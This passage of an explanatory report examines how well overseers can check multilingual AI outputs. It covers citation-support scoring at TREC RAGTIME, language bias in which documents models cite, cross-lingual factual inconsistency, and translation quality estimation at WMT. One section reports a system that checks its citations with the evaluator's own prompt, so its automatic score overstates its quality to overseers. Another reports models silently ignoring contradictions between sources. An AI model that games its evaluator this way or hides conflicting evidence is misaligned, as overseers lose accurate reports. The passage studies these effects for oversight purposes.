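| Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, one run | Four languages | 0.597 | 0.278 |
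| WueRAG | English only | 0.797 | 0.530 |
| Democritus University of Thrace, one run | English only | 0.971 | 0.475 |

The last two rows come from a version of the task that used only English stories. The gap is just as clear there, so the difficulty of judging across languages cannot fully explain it. WueRAG was the best of the English-only systems. According to NIST's *Proceedings* (2025), it deletes any sentence it cannot verify before delivering the report, but its human score is only 0.530.

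The missing labels could account for a good part of the gap. Assessors supplied 68 percent of the verdicts. If the missing verdicts were spread evenly across runs and the model rejected all of them, a run with flawless citations would score only about 0.68. Under that extreme assumption, assessors accepted about 94 percent of the sentences they saw from the best Crucible run, which almost exactly matches its automatic score. The same correction closes much less of the gap for other runs. It would raise the LangGraph agent from 0.487 to about 0.71, against an automatic score of 0.902, and the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences run from 0.278 to about 0.41, against 0.597. The assessors were probably stricter than Auto-ARGUE, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

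Lawrie and colleagues also used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two methods agree on the order of the systems. Tau is the share of pairs of systems that both methods put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For citation support, tau was 0.663, so the methods agreed on about 83 percent of pairs. A variant that allows for swaps between nearly equal systems gave only 0.521, so some of the disagreements involved systems with clearly different scores.

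For individual topics, the ordinary correlation between human and automatic scores for citation support was 0.440, so one score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. The automatic score can be of some use to a developer deciding which of two systems cites better, but it is weak evidence about the single report the analyst has in front of her.

### When the judge also edits the report

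The Crucible run's automatic score is high because the system checks its citations with exactly the same prompt as Auto-ARGUE. Dietz, Li and colleagues explain in *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025* that the system extracts candidate sentences from the documents, asks a language model whether the cited document supports each one, and drops those that fail. They write that their high scores are "by design" and warn that the circularity may expose a weakness in the evaluation.

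Two of their runs chose sentences by the model's confidence in the extraction, but only one had the citation check. NIST's *cru-ansR-conf-* (2025) records this selection method for the run with the check. With the check, the automatic score rose from 0.827 to 0.946, and the human score from 0.487 to 0.541. The check improved the citations, but an overseer who had only the automatic score would have thought the improvement about twice as large as the assessors found.

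Dietz and colleagues noticed another difference that the automatic judge, Auto-ARGUE, largely missed. In one version of Crucible, the model that extracts sentences sees the expected answer to each question, while in another it sees only the question. When people checked the citations on a sister track at TREC, the version without the answers scored 0.798 and the version with them 0.686. On RAGTIME, Auto-ARGUE gave the same two versions 0.921 and 0.912. The researchers suspect that a model that has seen the expected answer may write a sentence to fit it, whether or not the document fully supports that sentence. The sentence would look well supported at a glance, because the document is on the right subject and the sentence states what a reader would expect to find there.

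The Crucible run used English machine translations supplied by the organisers, according to its record. If its citation check also relied on those translations, it could not have caught a "not" that the translation had dropped.

However, translation was probably not the main reason for the low scores. Two of the research agents each ran in two versions, one labelled for machine translation and the other apparently for the original text. Assessors gave the first agent 0.487 with translations and 0.476 without, and the second 0.394 with translations and 0.417 without. The differences are small and go in opposite directions. Most unsupported sentences seem to arise when the model condenses or combines what it has read, whatever the language. The gap in the English-only task is consistent with this.

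### Is citation accuracy nearly solved?

Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems that include reasonable checks. The automatic scores above 0.9 and the best human scores from the 2024 pilot fit that view. The human scores for RAGTIME do not, since more than a third of the sentences in the best run failed. The strict rule and the missing labels make that figure too pessimistic, but they also leave no firm measurement to replace it. The analyst most needs to know whether a Russian citation fails more often than an English one, but the overview reports support by run, not by the language of the cited document.

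The organisers are less optimistic about coverage, the share of nuggets that a report contains in properly supported sentences. By the human scores, every run covered less than a quarter of the nuggets. Checking citations cannot show what a report leaves out, even if the checker reads Russian well.

Newer systems may well do better, because current models are far more capable than those used in the 2025 runs. The second year of the RAGTIME track was planned with Spanish in place of Arabic and without the English-only task, but its results do not appear to be public yet. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test, with assessors who read the sources, of the commercial deep-research products that people now use for such reports. Those products tend to write long reports, and RAGTIME's long reports have only automatic scores. The run that ranked first on those scores, whose label includes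 "GPT-5", received only 0.338 for citation support when human assessors scored its short reports.

### Which document the model cites

Assessors in these tests judge only the citations a system gives. But the system also chooses which of the documents it has read to cite, and language appears to influence that choice. English stories made up a quarter of the RAGTIME collection, but between a third and three fifths of the documents cited in most teams' short reports on the multilingual task. This alone doesn't prove a bias, since the requests were in English, and the English stories were longer than the others and may have been more useful.

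*Linguistic Nepotism*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, separates the effect of language from the effect of content. The researchers took 270 English questions of the kind people ask on Reddit, such as how fingerprint unlock works on phones, and English documents that people had collected for each. They machine-translated the documents into eight languages. OpenAI's o3 model then used the English documents to write a short report with citations for each question. The researchers kept only sentences with a single citation, where at least two of three LLM judges picked the cited document as the best support and a separate program found that the document implied the sentence. This left 792 sentences.

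The test itself concerns one predicted token. Suppose a question comes with five documents and the second supports a given sentence. The model under test receives the question, the documents and the sentence, followed by an opening bracket where the citation number belongs. The researchers look at whether its most probable next token is "2". They then replace the second document with its Russian translation, leave the other four in English, and look again. In symbols, for a language ℓ,

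Δ(ℓ) = Acc(ℓ) − Acc(English)

where Acc(ℓ) is the share of sentences for which the model predicts the right number when the cited document is in ℓ. A negative Δ means that the model cites the same content less accurately once it is no longer in English.

All six models chose the right document less often when it was in any of the eight other languages than when it was in English. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was right 85.9 percent of the time in English, 74.5 percent in Russian, 74.1 percent in Chinese and 67.3 percent in Arabic. Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, was right 60.0 percent of the time in English, 48.1 percent in Russian, 46.3 percent in Chinese, 43.2 percent in Arabic and 22.4 percent in Swahili. Llama 3.3 was much more accurate overall, but it lost about as much from English to Russian as Aya 23 did, 11.4 points against 11.9. For most models, this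 loss relative to English was greatest when the cited document was in the middle of the list.

The researchers call this a preference for English, which may overstate the finding. The sentence was in English, and so was every document the model could wrongly choose, so a model that was worse at matching an English sentence with a Russian text would produce the same figures. When the questions and reports were in other languages, the models often did best with the cited document in the question's language and the others in English. The effect therefore does not always favour English, but this result fits either explanation. The cause matters little to the overseer, since the citation is wrong in both cases.

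In a further experiment, the models sometimes cited an English passage that did not answer the question over a foreign-language one that did. The researchers took 231 questions from a Wikipedia dataset and gave the models two passages for each, one that answered the question and one that people had marked as irrelevant, though it was often on a related topic. Compared with having both passages in English, accuracy fell when only the relevant passage was in another language and rose when only the irrelevant one was.

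These are laboratory conditions, in which the models only had to add a number to a finished sentence. The effect did not vary with the quality of the machine translations. The models also did better with English documents when the researchers simulated the whole process and had the models write the reports themselves. All six models have openly available weights, and none is recent, so the size of the effect in current commercial systems is unknown.

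### When the overseer sees only readable citations

The analyst could be misled if she trusts the sentences with English citations and sets the others aside, because the citations she can read may be the less reliable ones. Suppose a report has 100 sentences, half resting on English documents and half on Russian ones, and every wrong citation points to an English document. Based on its figures, Llama 3.3 would cite correctly for about 43 of the English half and 37 of the Russian half. The analyst would then see about 63 English citations, and 20 of them, nearly a third, would be wrong. If all the sources had been in English, 14 percent would have been wrong. The example exaggerates the effect, because real errors would not all point to English documents.

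An overseer who cannot read the foreign-language sources can at least open the English ones. A sentence about a ministry's statement on a terminal may cite an English report from the same week that covers the terminal but does not mention the statement. A hurried overseer may see the terminal's name and move on, which would let a false claim through. A careful one will notice the omission and may delete the sentence, even though a Russian story that the system read but did not cite supports it.

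An auditor who samples only the English citations learns how often those support the answer, but not how often the foreign-language ones do. If a claim came from a foreign-language document but the answer cites a different source, the auditor will also count the claim as invented unless someone looks for the original document. A product that hides foreign-language links to keep the page tidy leaves all its users with only the English citations to check.

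Having a system cite only English sources does not solve the problem either. One team cited only English sources in its short reports for the multilingual RAGTIME task, and human scores for citation support in its five runs ranged from 0.223 to 0.469. Someone who reads only English could have found those failures by opening the links. But such a system leaves out whatever only the Arabic, Chinese and Russian stories reported, and its reader cannot tell what is missing.

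## Measurements of models giving different facts in different languages

Suppose the system tells the analyst, without searching, that the terminal handles four million tonnes of grain a year. She can have the question translated into Russian, ask it again and read the figure in the reply, which might be six million. Researchers call it cross-lingual inconsistency when a model gives different answers to the same factual question in different languages. To judge how much a mismatch should worry her or a match should reassure her, the analyst needs to know how often each occurs and why.

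### Counting agreement

Measurement starts from parallel questions, which ask for the same fact in several languages. von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, built a set of 58,807 facts from Wikidata, a public database, as multiple-choice questions in 12 languages, including English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, used 2,619 facts in 17 languages and let the models answer in their own words. For each pair of languages they computed

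consistency = facts answered correctly in both languages ÷ facts answered correctly in at least one

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 facts right in English, 60 in Russian and 50 in both. It is right in at least one language on 80 facts, so its consistency is 50/80, or 0.625. The 20 facts it gets wrong in both languages are not counted, so the score doesn't measure how often the model gives the same wrong answer in both. Leaving out such cases also raises the score. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was right in both languages in 64 percent of all cases, but its consistency score was 0.78.

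von Rad and colleagues also counted the facts on which a model's answers agreed in all 12 languages. Qwen 2.5, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, was consistently right on 5.3 percent of facts and consistently wrong on 1.7 percent. When all 12 languages agreed, then, the answer was wrong about a quarter of the time. For OLMo 2, a model of similar size trained mostly on English, the figures were 1.7 and 1.5 percent, so nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. If errors in different languages were independent, 12 languages would almost never settle on the same wrong option. The errors must have a common source, either in the model or, for some questions, in a faulty answer key.

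Both models are small, and larger ones do better. But *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), which put the same trivia questions to 30 models in six languages, found that several models with more than 20 billion parameters still varied noticeably between languages.

### Distance between answer distributions

A model may also give different answers when someone asks the same question twice in one language. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, therefore asked four models each question ten times at each of two levels of randomness, converted the answers into standard English forms, and compared how often each answer occurred. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P and Q are the shares of each answer in two languages, and M is the average of P and Q, then

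distance = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

where the sums run over all the answers. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the languages have no answer in common.

Suppose the analyst asks about the terminal ten times in English and gets "4 million" eight times and "6 million" twice. In Russian she gets the reverse. The average share of each answer is 0.5, so the English sum is

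0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278

The Russian sum is the same by symmetry, so the distance is √0.278, or about 0.53. If the Russian answers had instead been "4 million" six times and "6 million" four times, the distance would be 0.19, even though both languages would favour the same figure. A distance of 0.19 on a single question is weak evidence that the languages differ, because two batches of ten English answers could easily differ by that much.

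Manev's average distances ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. Chance probably contributes to these figures too, although the pattern was the same at both levels of randomness. The averages varied more by kind of fact, from 0.13 for capital cities to 0.40 for people's cities of origin and 0.41 for occupations. Manev chose kinds of facts that often have several correct answers, so a large distance may only mean that a model tends to give one true answer in Bulgarian and another in Korean.

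### Accepting true statements and rejecting false ones

The analyst might give the model a claim and ask whether it is true, instead of asking an open question. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 Wikidata facts in eight languages. They made four false versions of each fact by replacing its subject or object with either a random or a plausible alternative.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 accepted slightly more true statements in Korean (88.4 percent) than in German (85.4 percent). But when a false statement had a plausible new subject, the model rejected it only 29.4 percent of the time in Korean, compared with 55.6 percent in German. It therefore called about 71 percent of these false statements true in Korean. A "true" from this model multiplies the odds that the claim is correct by only 1.25 in Korean, compared with about 1.9 in German.

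Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean, which may explain part of the gap. Mistral Nemo showed a similar pattern, rejecting 53.0 percent of such statements in Japanese and 74.3 percent on average in the European languages. Qwen3, with 14 billion parameters, tended instead to reject statements. It accepted only 21.6 percent of true Korean statements, so its high rejection rates are weak evidence of what it knows. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no comparable gap between languages, but it had written the test sentences, which may have helped it. Asking an open question at least avoids the effect of a model's general tendency to answer "true" or "false".

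### The same document in another language

The tests so far concern facts from training, but language also matters when the model is given the document. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models professional translations of 150 articles, with 18 languages in all. The questions and correct answers stayed the same, and the models always answered in English. This matches the analyst's situation, where the model answers in English from a foreign-language source.

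The researchers scored each answer by how many words it shared with an English reference answer. On the harder, open-ended questions, the average score was 0.456 with English articles and 0.078 (about 17 percent) lower with articles in the other languages.

Some of this loss may come from wording. A model can copy phrases from an English article that also appear in the reference answer, but it has to choose its own English words when the article is in Portuguese. This would explain why the loss was already 0.061 for Portuguese, which has plenty of training data, while the average further loss beyond Portuguese was only 0.016. It would also explain why the losses were largest on questions that ask for literal extraction or reorganisation of the text. But people who compared pairs of answers preferred the one based on the better-resourced language in 61.6 percent of the cases where they had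 a preference, so answer quality probably does fall somewhat.

A developer who tests a system only on English articles therefore doesn't know how well it reads Russian ones. The amount of training data in a language only roughly predicted the size of the loss. For example, the loss was smaller for Swahili than for Portuguese, which has more training data.

### Why the answers differ

One explanation is that most models learn mainly from English text and use English as a pivot language. Researchers have proposed that such a model first maps a Russian question onto an internal representation that is closest to English, then retrieves the fact, and finally expresses the answer in Russian. The model can fail at the first step if it doesn't connect the Russian name of the terminal with what it has learned under the English name. It can also retrieve the right answer but fail to produce the Russian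 word for it.

Liu and colleagues tested the role of names by asking 12 models to translate the names in each fact. Models were more consistent between two languages when they translated names between them well, with a correlation above 0.7 for the subjects of the facts. Translating names was usually necessary for recalling a fact in both languages. When a model could translate neither the subject nor the answer in either direction, it recalled the fact in both languages less than 10 percent of the time. But translating names wasn't enough, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model could translate at least one of the two in at least one direction in 99 percent of cases and recalled the fact in both languages in only 60 percent.

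The researchers then added the English name in brackets to questions in other languages, so that a Japanese question about France also contained the word "France". Llama's consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.82, and that of the largest OLMo model rose from 0.39 to 0.55. Replacing the original name with the English one helped less, and it lowered the consistency of the smallest OLMo model from 0.27 to 0.24. Liu and colleagues also found that the English name raised the rank of the correct answer in the models' intermediate layers in several languages, as the pivot explanation predicts.

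The analyst often needs the reverse, an English answer about something that the model learned in Russian. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) studied local facts that probably appear in only one or a few languages, such as details about a Serbian monastery. After controlling for how well each of five reasoning models reads each language, it found that accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points higher when the language of the question shared a script with the language of the fact. Whether the two languages belonged to the same family, or were even the same language, made no significant further difference. Asking in English about a fact from a Russian, Chinese or Arabic source always involves a change of script.

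Names also appear to matter. Putting the name in its original language at the start of the reasoning trace raised accuracy by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 points on the rest. Training two models to consider how a name might have changed in translation brought modest gains. The models nearly always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question, so a readable trace does not show that the model has retrieved what it learned in another script.

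*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation. In Hindi, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answers that the organisation Kreeda Bharti dates from 1992, but in Hebrew it often gets the year wrong. Its Hebrew answers are spread around the right year, whereas they would be expected to fall almost anywhere if the model had no access to the fact in Hebrew. In the paper's mathematical model, the same answer is the most likely in both languages, but probability is spread more evenly across answers in the second language. For example, 1992 might have a probability of 90 percent in Hindi and 40 percent in Hebrew, with the rest divided among many other years. A single Hindi answer and a single Hebrew answer would then often differ, but the most common answer across many attempts would be the same in both languages.

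To test this, Piratla and colleagues drew ten answers per question from each of five models, including GPT-5. The gap between languages shrank steadily as they averaged more answers, which would not happen if the models tended to give a different answer in each language. The researchers estimate that noise of this kind accounts for 90 to 95 percent of examples. The two explanations are compatible, since a name that the model only partly recognises could make its answers noisy. In the same study, putting the original names into the translated questions removed 60 to 70 percent of the gap for an earlier generation of Gemini models.

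If the noise explanation is right, a difference between one English answer and one Russian answer is weak evidence of a real conflict, and the analyst should ask several times in each language. She can't get the same benefit by switching off the model's randomness. When the researchers switched it off, Gemini dated Kreeda Bharti to 1986 every time, whereas its answers with randomness on had averaged 1991.7.

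### Training and steering for consistency

Developers can also change the model. Von Rad and colleagues compared four ways of training Qwen 2.5 on their facts. The table shows the changes in percentage points. The last column gives results on general exam questions in languages with more and with less training data.

| Method | Right in all 12 languages | Consistently wrong | Recall in the model's own words | Exam questions |
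|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3 | 1.7 | 47.7 | 68.6 / 50.1 |
| Training on correct answers | +3.4 | −0.2 | +2.8 | −1.3 / −2.9 |
| Matching answer probabilities across languages (DCO) | +6.5 | +1.3 | −0.6 | −0.4 / −0.5 |
| Anchoring other languages to English (CM-Align) | +1.6 | +0.2 | +5.6 | −2.0 / −3.2 |
| Rewarding correct answers, with a bonus for all 12 (GRPO) | +2.4 | 0.0 | +9.4 | −0.6 / −2.1 |

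The method that made the model most consistent did not improve its recall in its own words, and all four methods lowered its exam results. DCO also raised the share of consistent errors from 1.7 to 3.0 percent, and on OLMo 2 from 1.5 to 4.1 percent. Unanimous answers were still slightly more reliable than before, because the correct ones had increased even more. But the analyst would find fewer mistakes by comparing languages, since more of the mistakes would be the same in every language. Anchoring other languages to English could have a similar effect, because a Russian answer that the developer has trained to match the English one is barely an independent check.

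Giving the models further general training on parallel texts before applying these methods reduced Qwen's recall in its own words by 8.8 points and OLMo's by 7.5.

Manev did not change the facts but tried to make Gemma 3 answer English questions as it would answer them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The simplest method was a prompt that told the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person from the target country. On one set of test questions, this reduced the distance between the English and Bulgarian answers from 0.58 to 0.49. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state as it runs, reduced the distance to 0.50 but did more damage to other answers. In one setting for Bulgarian, it made answers worse for 182 ordinary subjects and better for 36. Small trained additions to the model had very little effect on ordinary facts, but their benefits didn't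 carry over to questions about everyday customs. On those questions, the prompt raised the share of answers typical of the target country from about 33 to 86 percent.

An overseer could use such a prompt to get some idea, in English, of what the model would answer in Bulgarian. But a distance of 0.49 is still large, so the prompt is a poor substitute for asking in Bulgarian. In addition, Manev aimed to match the other language's answers, whether or not they were more accurate.

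### When retrieved documents contradict each other

A system that retrieves news in several languages can also find stories that contradict each other, such as one in Russian and one in English. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) planted such contradictions in real news text. One article named John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of Cinderfax, a band that doesn't exist, and an article in another language gave a different surname. They asked 12 models who the vocalist was, then swapped the languages of the two articles and asked again. If a model picked the name in the Chinese article both times, it was choosing by language.

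The models almost never mentioned the contradiction. With 25,000 words of news to read, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 13 of 2,400 answers and a single name in 2,385. The researchers had told the models to give only the full name, which discourages a longer answer, but without that instruction the models still left most contradictions unmentioned. The researchers also ran reasoning models at their lowest effort. They cite other work in which strong models found somewhat more than half of the contradictions when told to look for them.

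Language seldom decided which name a model chose. In the long texts, it did so in at most about 8 percent of comparisons for any model and pair of languages. When language did decide, the models clearly disfavoured Russian. Out of 1,200 comparisons, GPT-5 mini followed English over Russian 93 times and Russian over English 4 times. The models could find names in all-Russian collections, so poor reading of Russian doesn't explain this. They tended to favour Chinese in the longest texts. Models from China and from Western countries showed broadly similar patterns. Several models also preferred the language of the question.

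That last preference was much stronger in an experiment by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*. They gave six models a true passage in one language and a false passage in another, using ten languages in all. On questions whose answer is a name, GPT-4o mini was right 50 to 66 percent of the time when the question was in the language of the true passage, and 12 to 29 percent when it was in the language of the false one. The results varied within these ranges depending on what the model could already answer without the passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 65 to 80 percent of the time in the first case and 17 to 38 percent in the second.

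The models in this experiment had to answer in the language of the question, so they could copy a name from a passage in that language but had to translate it from a passage in the other. This probably explains some of the difference from Östling and Kurfalı's results. In yes-or-no questions that required reasoning, passages in languages with more training data were more persuasive. For names, a shared script mattered more than the amount of training data, and Swahili or Icelandic passages could correct a model better than Chinese ones.

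When Zhao and colleagues showed the models a single false passage in the language of the question, the models kept a correct answer about a name only 13 percent of the time on average.

An analyst who asks in English may therefore get the English story's version even when the Russian story is right. Models also tend to cite English documents, so she may see an English link and no sign that another source disagreed. One remedy is to extract an answer from each document separately and then compare the answers, as *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) does for Chinese and English sources. The system did much better than models given all the documents at once, but a simple rule-based program also got a perfect score on the original test, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle ordinary news.

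### Model errors and real differences between sources

Sources in two languages may also differ for good reasons. Russian pages might report how much grain the terminal can handle, while English pages report how much it handled last year. The chess champion Boris Spassky was born in Leningrad and later became a French citizen, so "Russia" and "France" are both defensible answers to a question about his citizenship. A model that gives one answer in English and the other in Russian may be reflecting what people write in each language. Training it to give the same answer in every language could hide a difference the overseer needs to know about.

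The analyst can partly tell these cases apart. If the model gives many different figures in Russian, it is probably uncertain. If its answers change to the English figure once she adds the terminal's English name, it probably hadn't recognised the Russian name. If the answers are consistent within each language but differ between the two, the sources may really differ, or the model may have learned a mistake in one language. *KoSimpleQA* (2025) found that translating Korean questions into English changed how models answered. It lists differences in training data, in instruction training and in when models refuse to answer as possible reasons, which is a reason not to assume a single cause.

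To find out which reason applies, she needs a dated Russian document with the six million figure and a definition of what it measures. Repeating the question can't settle this, because every reply comes from the same model.

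## Automatic scoring of translations without a reference translation

The analyst can check the translation without relying on the same model by running a quality estimation (QE) program, which compares the Russian sentence with the English one. Older automatic scores also needed a human reference translation, and if she had one, she would not need the machine translation. She can run QE on a story in any language, but she cannot verify the result herself.

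### What the scorers learn from

Most QE programs are trained on judgements by people who read both languages, and how those people record their judgements affects how much a missing *не* ("not") counts against a translation. In direct rating, an annotator gives each translation a number. Guidance at the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) describes 0 percent as broken, 33 as flawed, 66 as good and 100 as perfect.

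Editing effort is the number of changes a person makes to correct the translation, divided by the length of the corrected text. An editor corrects the sentence about the ministry by replacing "confirmed" with "did not confirm", which is three changes in a sentence of 13 words, or 0.23. A clumsy but accurate sentence can easily need more changes than this mistranslation.

Annotators can also mark which words are wrong and rate how serious each error is. Under MQM, a common scheme, a translation usually loses one point for a minor error and five for a major one. The reversed sentence would therefore lose as many points as a sentence with five misplaced commas.

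The output of a QE program takes similar forms. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Italian "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"), mistranslated as "I don't speak Spanish!" One program might score this at 25 percent, while another might highlight the wrong words. Some language models add a written reason. Highlights are more useful in incoming translation, because the overseer can read the highlighted words. But a dropped word leaves nothing in the translation to highlight. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) prompts the model to write "missing" when an error has no position in the text.

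### A learned scorer and a prompted one

COMETKiwi belongs to the COMET family of learned scorers. It splits the original and the translation into word pieces and feeds both to a multilingual encoder, a network that turns each piece into a list of numbers reflecting its context. Another small network condenses these numbers into one score. The developers trained COMETKiwi on translations that people had rated at WMT from 2017 to 2019 and on another rated collection, adjusting the program until its scores came close to the ratings.

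This training does not single out negation. The word *не* changes the encoder's numbers, but its effect on the score depends on how many of the rated examples were good translations with one reversed meaning. There were probably few, because good systems seldom produce such sentences. COMETKiwi also gives no reason for its score, so if the sentence gets 0.81, the analyst can't tell whether it has a small stylistic flaw or says the opposite of the original. A newer related model, xCOMET, predicts a score and also marks the parts of the translation likely to contain errors.

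*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) prompts a general language model, GPT-4.1 mini, three times instead of training one. For accuracy, the model receives the original and the translation and looks for changes of meaning. For fluency, it receives only the translation. For consistency, it receives the whole translated document and checks, for example, whether one company appears under two names. The model quotes each error, rates its severity from 1 to 4 and gives a short reason. A program then merges the lists of errors, and the score is the negative of the summed severities. A translation with no listed errors scores 0 and counts as error-free.

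In the analyst's case, the fluency and consistency prompts would find no errors, since her sentence is good English and agrees with the rest of the report. Only the accuracy prompt could expose the error, and only if the model detects *не*. The sentence should then score −4, with a reason she can read in English. Otherwise it scores 0, the same as a perfect translation.

The method finds real errors of this sort. In a German translation of a Czech news story, it flagged a region mistranslated as a mountain range and a tradition of making files mistranslated as a tradition of pilgrims. A reader who knows only German would probably miss both.

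### Accuracy at WMT

Lavie and colleagues compared 48 scoring programs with human ratings in 16 language pairs. Thirteen pairs are translations from English into languages such as Russian, Chinese and Egyptian Arabic, and the other three do not involve English. The comparison therefore did not cover translation into English, which the analyst depends on.

The programs were much better at comparing translation systems than at comparing single translations. With a simple prompt and no reference, GPT-4.1 ranked two systems in the same order as people did in 85 percent of cases. For two translations of the same passage, its ranking matched theirs only 49 percent of the time. This second measure is stricter because it counts ties, and random guessing would score about 40 percent on it. Errors on single passages largely cancel out when a developer averages scores over hundreds of passages, but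 the analyst has only one.

The best program without a reference, GEMBA-v2, scored 53 percent on single passages. The organisers also included a control that read only the translation. It scored 49.4 percent, slightly more than GPT-4.1 (48.9) or COMETKiwi (48.4). A program can therefore match these two without comparing the translation with the original, presumably because awkward translations are often inaccurate too. The analyst's sentence is fluent but wrong, so this kind of agreement is of little use to her.

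Marking the exact errors was even harder. The table shows how well the marks of three programs and a second human annotator matched those of the first human annotator. F1 is high only if the marks cover most of the text that the first annotator marked and little else. The xCOMET model also had a reference translation. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes GemSpanEval, a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on WMT annotations. AIP prompts OpenAI's reasoning models to mark errors.

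| Direction | xCOMET-XXL | GemSpanEval | AIP | Second human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Russian | 11.5 | 10.6 | 11.5 | 26.4 |
| English–Chinese | 6.8 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 12.3 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11.5 | 20.6 | 4.6 | 78.0 |
| English–Ukrainian | 5.7 | 4.1 | 9.0 | 36.9 |
| Czech–German | 8.7 | 10.0 | 15.1 | 35.0 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 21.9 | 20.7 | 14.1 | – |

The human figure for Arabic is high because many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and annotators marked the whole passage as wrong. In Russian and Chinese, where errors were smaller and more scattered, even two people mostly marked different text.

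Lavie and colleagues also tested whether the programs could pick out catastrophic translations, those that people had rated below 10 out of 100. They gave each program the cut-off that worked best for it on the test data, which inflates the scores. For Arabic, the best programs reached an F1 of 84, compared with 98 for the second annotator. But a control given only the English original scored 76, because so many of the translations were bad. Catastrophic translations into Russian were rare, and the best programs scored 16, while the second annotator and the control both scored 13.

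Some of these poor results reflect incomplete human annotations. *Beyond Prompts* had professional linguists mark errors in 600 English–Russian translations from WMT much more carefully. Measured against two of the linguists, a third linguist found 65 percent of the severe errors, and the ordinary WMT annotators found 27 percent. A program that correctly flagged a severe error could therefore easily lose points at WMT because the annotator had missed it.

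Of the severe errors that experts marked, the learned scorer xCOMET-XXL found 34 percent and an older prompt, GEMBA-MQM, found 45 percent. GPT-5.4 found 75 percent with a new prompt that included carefully chosen examples. Merging the judgments of three models raised this to 82 percent, and 71 percent of the errors that the merged system called severe matched a severe error marked by an expert. The researchers appear to have developed the method on the same 600 translations, so it may do somewhat worse on new text. They also tested a single-model version on five other language pairs, including Chinese–English, and report that several of their design principles carried over.

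If the 82 percent also held for the analyst's Russian stories and she followed up every alarm, the chance of an error in a report resting on ten negated statements would fall from about 50 percent to about 12 percent with a weak translator. But nobody seems to have measured how often scoring catches negations lost in translation from Russian into English.

The accuracy of automatic scoring also depends on the subject and style of the text. Lavie and colleagues note that trained scorers do worse in domains they have not seen, and their test covered only news, short stories, social media and transcribed speech. In pilot runs on transcribed speech, Kim and colleagues found that their prompts led the model to mark "um" and "uh" as translation errors, and they had to add a rule to ignore them. Port notices or insurance contracts may cause similar problems that no one has found yet.

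According to WMT (2026), the 2026 round covers 21 language pairs, again with none into English. The conference programme, Machine Translate's *WMT26*, lists the official findings with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". Such models would help overseers whose documents are too confidential to send to an outside company. The programme also lists a paper titled "Translation Direction Predicts Automatic Metric Reliability", another reason not to assume that results for English–Russian hold for Russian–English.

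### How a good correlation can hide a wrong dose

An automatic scorer can miss every critical error and still correlate strongly with human ratings. For example, its scores might match human ratings exactly on 995 of 1,000 translations, with those ratings averaging 80 and having a standard deviation of 15. The other five translations are fluent, but each has a wrong dose, a wrong name or a missing "not". People rate these five at 10 and the scorer gives them 90. The correlation between scores and ratings across all 1,000 translations is still 0.93.

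Correlation mostly reflects how well a program scores common flaws, such as stiff phrasing and poor word choice. Critical errors are rare, so they barely affect it. They are also often small. "5 mg" and "50 mg" differ by one character, and a program that has learned to measure general similarity between two texts may give a translation almost the same score with either dose.

For this reason, some researchers separately test whether a program can detect critical errors, by having it judge yes or no whether a translation changes the meaning. *How Small Can You Go?* does this for English–German with models of under two billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a personal device. An overseer learns more from this kind of test than from a correlation, provided the results include how many critical errors the program missed.

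### Choosing a cut-off

To act on a score, an overseer must choose a cut-off below which translations need checking. In 2026 WMT added a task in which programs classify translations as error-free or not, so that people can use the error-free ones without further checking. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe how they chose a cut-off for their entry, which asks GPT-5.4 for a score without an explanation. In their development data, a translation counted as error-free if annotators had rated it at 85 or more and marked no errors. Raising the cut-off catches more bad translations but sends more good ones back for checking.

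The cut-off that works best on old data may not work best on new data, and WMT had changed its annotation method. Garland and Berger therefore preferred prompts that worked about equally well over a range of cut-offs, rather than prompts that scored higher but only over a narrow range. They had suitable human ratings for only two language pairs, English–Chinese and English–German.

The scorer's two developers had no real test set for Northern Sámi, and neither speaks the language. They took 2,000 passages and damaged half of them with random punctuation errors, dropped words, added words and stray English. They acknowledge that this is far from a real test set. Random damage is probably much easier to detect than a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. Developers who build a scorer for a language they can't read are in much the same position as the overseer who will use it.

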